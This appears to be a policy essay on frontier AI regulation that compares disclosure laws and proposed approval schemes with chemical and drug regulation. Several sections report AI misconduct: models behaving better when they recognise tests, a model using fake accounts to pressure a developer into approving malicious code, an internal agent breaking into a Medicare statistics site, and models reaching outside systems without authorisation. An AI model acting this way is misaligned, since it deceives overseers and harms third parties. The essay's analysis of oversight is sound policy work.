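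SB 53 requires more disclosure from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In their reports, they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also "write, implement, and comply with" a published safety framework, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. Every few months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not give the state power to hold back a model because its report is missing or poor.

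Because each developer writes its own framework, a vague one is hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had seen no sign this one could.

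Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed a provision, passed by the legislature in June 2025, that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

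### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to "no data, no market" is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gave the department the information it asked for. The model would not need a good test result to be released. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

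Other proposals would replace state laws with national ones. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a broader bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its tests), risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The audits would go beyond California's law, which relies on developers' own accounts.

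Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block models it considered unsafe, and override state laws.

Congress had passed none of these by the autumn. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the inaction to a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. Mowshowitz considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted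 that it was better than no law because it would override so much state law.

| Law or proposal | Status | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Enforceable since August 2026 | Filing a report, for companies that signed the Code |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Neither. A report is due, but a missing or poor one leads to a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Neither |
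| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Supplying data and taking part in federal tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Neither, according to the sponsors' summary |
| Senate draft | Draft | The government not judging the model unsafe |

### Scores for frameworks and reports

The safety frameworks that SB 53 makes binding have scored badly in outside reviews. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not give a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or say at what level of capability they would stop development. A company that copied the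 best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers a wider range of practices, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation. The panel also considered companies' answers to a survey, so a company could lose marks by not replying.

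Stanford researchers' *Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses 100 indicators to measure only how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so some of the drop may come from a harder test.

All three rate what companies write down. A developer could score well by fully describing a weak test, and the reviewers had no way to repeat the tests. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can check a company's claims than of whether the claims are true.

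### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed several long reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. In some cases, METR had access to unpublished evidence.

In March METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It also mentioned minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a regulator judging a report before release doesn't have.

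Another Anthropic report from February argued that there was very little risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on this risk for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reason that weakens as models improve. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

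Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They read a version with examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and these examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore probably have been too reassured. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. After comments from Anthropic, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of the methodology, but kept all its conclusions.

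In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another part of the August report and drew on much more unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

These reviews don't show that Anthropic's reports are worse than other companies'. Anthropic published a long argument and let outsiders read the unpublished parts, which gave reviewers much more to criticise than a few pages of test scores would. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) they use internally. But METR needs each company's permission to see anything, so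 a company with more to hide can refuse access.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. If the next model misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the developer can accurately report a 75% reduction in misbehaviour during tests.

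In March, METR named this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested whether Opus 4.6 behaves as intended. Anthropic also listed it as a limitation in its August report, and acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Some test results are already ambiguous because the models may have known they were being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 and newer models. During the tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. If the two organisations with the best access to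 the evidence can't agree, a regulator who reads only the scores probably can't tell which explanation is right.

### Incidents disclosed late

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the break-in, the agent had tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency.

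Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address for security tips from the public at the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

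The breach therefore went unreported for 83 days. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54, but it knew for at least the last 29. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

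California's SB 53 probably would not have forced an earlier report. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The EU's deadlines are shorter. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia had no law specifically on AI safety, and its government now plans to introduce one in 2027.

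Anthropic also found some incidents late. On 30 July 2026 it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases. It had searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the search missed a set of records. Staff noticed the omission in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

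All four incidents happened because an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later withdrew that statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has agreed that the company could have handled this better.

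Anthropic seems to have been slow because it hadn't looked in the right place, and preparing for an outside review led it to look again. The first 54 days of OpenAI's delay may have a similar explanation, but the next 29 do not. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can shorten only the delay after that point, such as those 29 days.

### Why developers disclose less than they know

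Developers say that full disclosure would be dangerous. A detailed account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons could help someone misuse it, and a description of a safeguard's weaknesses would help people get around it. SB 53 allows for these risks. A developer may remove details to protect security or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it left out, justify the omission as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

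Some gaps in safeguards stay out of reports because the developer hasn't found them. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in that report that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months. It then judged the risk to be higher than it had in its earlier assessment.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster competitors would hurt Anthropic's business and might also increase the risk to everyone, so the public can't tell from this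 explanation which concern mattered more. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know how much of the argument they have to take on trust.

Test methods are also immature. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic's best tests of automated research are saturated: models now score so high on them that it is hard to tell from the results how capable the models are. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. These problems are a good reason not to write today's tests into law, but they do little to justify leaving out results, since a developer can publish a result and explain how uncertain it is.

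Developers also want to be free to change their procedures. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy, and Calvin objects that the framework contains no binding provisions on models used only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so a report due at a model's public release would have come too late to warn anyone about it.

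## Which lessons carry over to AI evaluations

Most people who want developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it have taken medicines as their precedent. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, called for an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (Shibu, 2026: *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Fewer people have argued for following chemical rules. Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, applied "no data, no market" to AI, but only as a thought experiment. The two precedents lead to different rules, because ECHA lets a company sell a chemical once its file is complete, whereas the FDA studies a drug's file and can refuse approval.

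### How AI models differ from chemicals

Every drum of norvane holds the same substance, so another laboratory can repeat a rat study done by an agreed method, and the result will still apply in ten years. A frontier model, by contrast, may change within months. Its developer designs most of the tests, and the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

| | Industrial chemicals | Frontier AI models | Effect on an evidence rule |
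|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that file | Thousands | A handful | Easier |
| Product | Stable for decades | Changes often, even after release | Harder |
| Tests | Agreed guidelines and laboratory standards | Mostly the developer's own | Harder |
| Behaviour under test | Same as elsewhere | May differ | Harder |
| Danger before sale | Mostly to workers and neighbours | Internal use can harm people anywhere | Harder |
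| Secret production | Possible in a small plant | Needs a large data centre | Easier |

AI developers are few enough that officials could examine every filing, whereas ECHA can check only a small share of the dossiers it receives. Suppose ten developers each file eight reports a year, and a proper review takes five specialists six weeks. That is 2,400 person-weeks of work, or about 52 full-time reviewers. Fifty-two specialists would be hard to recruit, but American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 (Carpenter and Ezell 2024, *An FDA for AI?*).

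In the earlier worked example, ECHA would need no fine to deter weak filings if it audited every filing and recognised every weak one. If it still audited every filing but recognised only half of the weak ones, it would need a fine of €1.3m. For AI, recognising weak reports is therefore a bigger difficulty than auditing all of them.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval depends on molecules being easy to identify, regulators knowing which firms are developing medicines, and clinical trials being hard to hide. Doctors also have decades of statistics on harms such as liver damage. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A customer can train a model further or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and either step may change its risks. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model can still do harm if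 someone steals it.

The incentive to keep regulators' goodwill may work better for AI than for chemicals. A drug company makes much of its money from its newest products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge the next one. Frontier AI developers release models even more often than drug companies release drugs, whereas a chemical company may register a solvent once and hear nothing from ECHA for ten years.

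Bogen (2026) thinks chemicals are a neglected comparison for AI in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* In both fields, the science of measurement is immature, harm can build up slowly, and companies hold much of the evidence. Bogen also sees limits to the comparison. The number of chemicals to regulate is limited, whereas the number of models keeps growing, and a small adjustment can make a model less safe. Because many models produce text and images, restricting them also raises questions of free expression that restricting chemicals doesn't.

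### Proposals for approving models

In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced AI models. Under the framework Blumenthal's office published, a licence would depend on whether the company had programmes for testing models before deployment, managing risks and reporting incidents. These conditions concern procedures, so a company could meet them even if its model did badly in the tests.

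*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and argues for seriously considering a true approval system, but only after governments have taken several preparatory steps. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They think the conditions for approval may not exist yet, mainly because testing rules would be hard to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They also don't assume that approval should be the end goal of regulation.

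Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can learn from experience. A 1906 law let the US government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but the government had no general power to review new drugs before sale until the 1930s. Companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. European regulators long accepted summaries of the experimental data, then moved towards the stricter American practice. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a weakness for AI, since regulators can't count on learning from a disaster that might be hard to recover from.

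*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. This avoids deciding when an altered model counts as new, and it can cover internal use. However, a good review of a company's procedures is weak evidence about the next model it releases.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 combine these ideas in different ways. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would require models to meet federal safety standards and place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. A revised FRONTIER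 Act would set no binding federal standards and, like MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

Only the SAFE draft clearly covers an internal model like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes a milder remedy, in which developers would register frontier models with a government body even if they did not plan to release them.

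### Reading the evidence

ECHA rejects few dossiers at its entry check but finds gaps in most of those it examines later. An AI office that only confirms that a report has arrived would probably miss a lot too. To do better, it needs staff who can judge the tests and access to the unredacted report, since the information Anthropic withheld from the public made METR trust Anthropic's monitoring less.

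Such staff and methods may not be available soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". It warns that Congress could override state laws at once, years before anything replaces them. This is a strong objection to overriding state law early but a weaker one to substantive review, since officials can begin by rejecting reports whose conclusions don't follow from their own data.

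Governments could also leave the reading to private firms. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that developers buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government, which would encourage the regulators to invent better methods. But a regulator that has to attract customers may be tempted to be lenient, and the government would need its own experts to notice. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor will be less independent than BfR was of the companies whose dossiers it read.

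### Random audits

The German audits gave a better estimate of how common defects were than ECHA's checks did, because BfR did not choose dossiers for looking suspicious. With only about 80 AI reports a year, officials could review all the reports and sample the evidence in them.

For example, a developer might state that its model never tried to deceive anyone in 20,000 recorded test runs. If an auditor reads 300 of these at random and finds no deception, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because

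(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Nearly 200 runs could still be deceptive. Random sampling is good at showing whether a company generally describes its evidence correctly but poor at finding rare, disastrous behaviour, so auditors would also have to search for the worst cases. They should publish the two results separately, because the public may otherwise mistake the failure rate among suspicious cases for the overall rate.

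### Withdrawing a model

By 2018 ECHA had revoked hardly any registrations over missing data, and companies keep selling during compliance checks. Withdrawing an AI model would be easier if it runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch off access within hours. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) reports that US export controls have already led Anthropic to pull Fable, which was widely available, and a version of Mythos for selected users.

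Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it, so a regulator can only refuse such a model effectively before release. Even when a model can be withdrawn, officials may hesitate if hospitals and banks use it every day. A regulator that can only ban a model or do nothing will usually do nothing, so it also needs smaller sanctions, such as limiting the number of users or suspending one risky function until the developer provides the evidence. Taking a model off the market also doesn't restrict how the developer uses it internally.

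### New reports for changed models

Companies neglected to update many REACH dossiers, and outdated files would be a bigger problem for AI because the product itself changes. A report on a model that could only answer questions is of little use once the developer lets it browse the web and use a bank account.

The rule needs a clear trigger, such as further training, new tools or a higher score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Companies could then stay just below the threshold, as they can with tonnage. If a five-point rise in the score requires a new report, four updates of four points each would raise it by 16 points without one. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version. Developers would object, with some justification, that they adjust models constantly, often to fix safety problems. They should release urgent fixes immediately and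 submit the report afterward.

### Registering tests in advance

The EU's notification rule for pesticide studies makes it hard for a company to leave out a bad result, because the laboratory would also have to keep quiet about the study. Frontier AI developers run most of their tests themselves, so there is often no second party who could report a missing result.

AI developers run far more tests than any pesticide company. If they had to register each one, officials would receive more notices than they could review, and researchers might stop running informal experiments that could reveal a new danger. A more practical rule would make developers register only the evaluations that the release decision will depend on, and keep records of the rest for inspectors.

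Registration should cover a test's settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, as well as its name. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of independent attempts. In 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A developer that chooses which figure to report after seeing the results could truthfully report 5%, even though the 92% is more relevant to an attacker who has time for 50 attempts.

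Registration doesn't guarantee that anyone finishes or reports a study. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of 85 studies that companies had promised to do on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments. Someone has to follow up on missing results, which is easier with ten AI developers than with an entire drug industry.

### Substitutes for tests

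The failure rate tripled when BfR's auditors read the adaptations in REACH dossiers. AI developers may make their own read-across argument, that a new model is similar enough to the last one for the old results to hold. This can be reasonable for a minor update, and repeating months of tests after every adjustment would waste effort that could go into better tests.

A regulator could accept the argument on condition that it chooses a few of the old tests and has someone repeat them on the new model. If the results differ from the old ones, the developer would have to repeat the remaining tests. The regulator needs to choose the tests itself, because a developer that knows which tests to expect can prepare for them.

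Medicine also relies on substitute measures. The FDA approves many cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers can later check how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival, though they still argue about the results. It is much harder to check whether a model's score on a biology quiz predicts how much it would help someone make a weapon, because nobody can run a trial to find out. Such a score is more useful for identifying a possible danger than for ruling one out.

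### Independent measurement

Monitors at factory fences nearly always found more pollution than companies' estimates implied. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of what models do in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Outside investigators could examine a random sample of these records for deception or attempts to get around restrictions. They could also study a model's internal workings. However, Carpenter and Ezell note that researchers have developed many of the methods for doing this on small models, and that it was uncertain how much they would reveal about large ones.

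Monitoring AI models in use requires access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. METR currently needs each company's permission, which is like letting factories decide whether their emissions are monitored. Privacy is a more serious obstacle than it is with air pollution, because records of model use contain people's medical questions and business plans. Investigators could start with the developer's own internal use, which involves less confidential information from outsiders and caused some of the worst known incidents. But monitoring finds a danger only after the model is in use, so it can't replace tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone uses them.

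### Saying what nobody tested

A REACH dossier can comply with the law without containing a cancer study, and a reader may take the lack of one as a sign that the chemical is safe. An AI developer could easily list the hazards it did not test for, or tested for only in an older version of the model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would require companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work to disclose their known risks and "testing limitations" to the government.

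If developers could write this list freely, they would probably make it long and useless to protect themselves, as many businesses do with Proposition 65 warnings. A standard form would help. It would list the same hazards for every developer, who would mark each one "tested", "tested with a weaker method" or "not tested". But the form could include only hazards that somebody had thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

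### Would fixed tests freeze the science?

Critics of detailed rules fear that companies will keep running the tests the law names long after scientists have found better ones. REACH provides some support for this. The law allows animal tests only as a last resort, yet according to Stoykova's *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, regulatory practice still relies heavily on them despite newer methods and the scientific limits of animal studies. AI tests become outdated much faster, and one can become useless within a year because every new model passes it.

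But REACH also let companies replace standard tests with other evidence, and many filed weak arguments instead. A law that names no tests would give AI developers even more room to do this. As a compromise, the law could name the harms, such as help with biological weapons, and let an agency revise the tests. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. It gives a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The agency would then have to keep revising its requirements, which agencies are often slow to do.

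*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Singer and colleagues support laws such as California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. This approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), avoids locking companies into fixed tests. Its success depends on officials checking the evidence, and Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its capacity to do so.

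### Would the rules protect large companies?

Large developers can afford evaluations more easily than small ones. If a full programme costs $20 million a year, that is 2% of a $1 billion development budget but 20% of a $100 million one. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to require testing protocols and pre-deployment evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had earlier urged Congress to make developers disclose their test methods before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Rules that suit their supporters may still be good, but legislators should ask whether smaller developers could afford to comply.

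The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer must undergo an annual audit only if it has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Other developers that train a model above the computing threshold only have to file incident and transparency reports. However, spending is a rough measure of danger, as tonnage is for chemicals, and it becomes less accurate as training gets cheaper.

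There is little sign so far that the EU's AI Act has kept models off the market. In GovAI's analysis of 375 language models, 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo 2026). Data protection law accounted for most of the regulatory delays. But GovAI published these figures before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they can't show how enforcement will affect releases.

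### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose 2,000 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and a new model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. On average, someone would succeed about once every 17 years instead of once every 50. Evaluators could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether to release the model, because it may also speed up medical research. If the law sets no limit on risk, a developer can submit excellent evidence that its model poses a serious danger and still release it.

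*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* therefore proposes that government agencies first define levels of hazard for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards that each level requires. Without such standards, it argues, "nothing else works". *No data, no market* (2023), by the campaign group ClientEarth, explains the failings of REACH differently. It argues that the principle remained a slogan because the information requirements were vague and did not cover all substances.

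The chemical record doesn't support the strongest version of the first argument. Registration under REACH involves no official decision that a risk is acceptable, yet companies declared thousands of additional hazards, and authorities used the dossiers to decide which substances to investigate. Evidence can be useful without a pass mark if somebody else has the power and the will to act on it. But authorities often took years to act, and that delay is less tolerable if an AI model could do great damage in its first month.

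Setting a standard would not end the argument either. Bogen writes that American agencies in the 1970s drew very different conclusions about the same chemicals from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 the National Research Council advised them to keep the scientific estimate of a risk separate from the decision about whether to accept it. Bogen wants the same separation for AI, where it is often unclear whether a developer's choice of test has already determined the conclusion. Politicians can still interfere with the assumptions. In 2025 President Trump told the US nuclear regulator, without citing new evidence, to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

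The SAFE AI draft would have the government set the standards. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Developers will have replaced today's models by then, and probably many of today's tests. A standard written now would last longer if it limited the harm itself instead of setting a passing score on a test.
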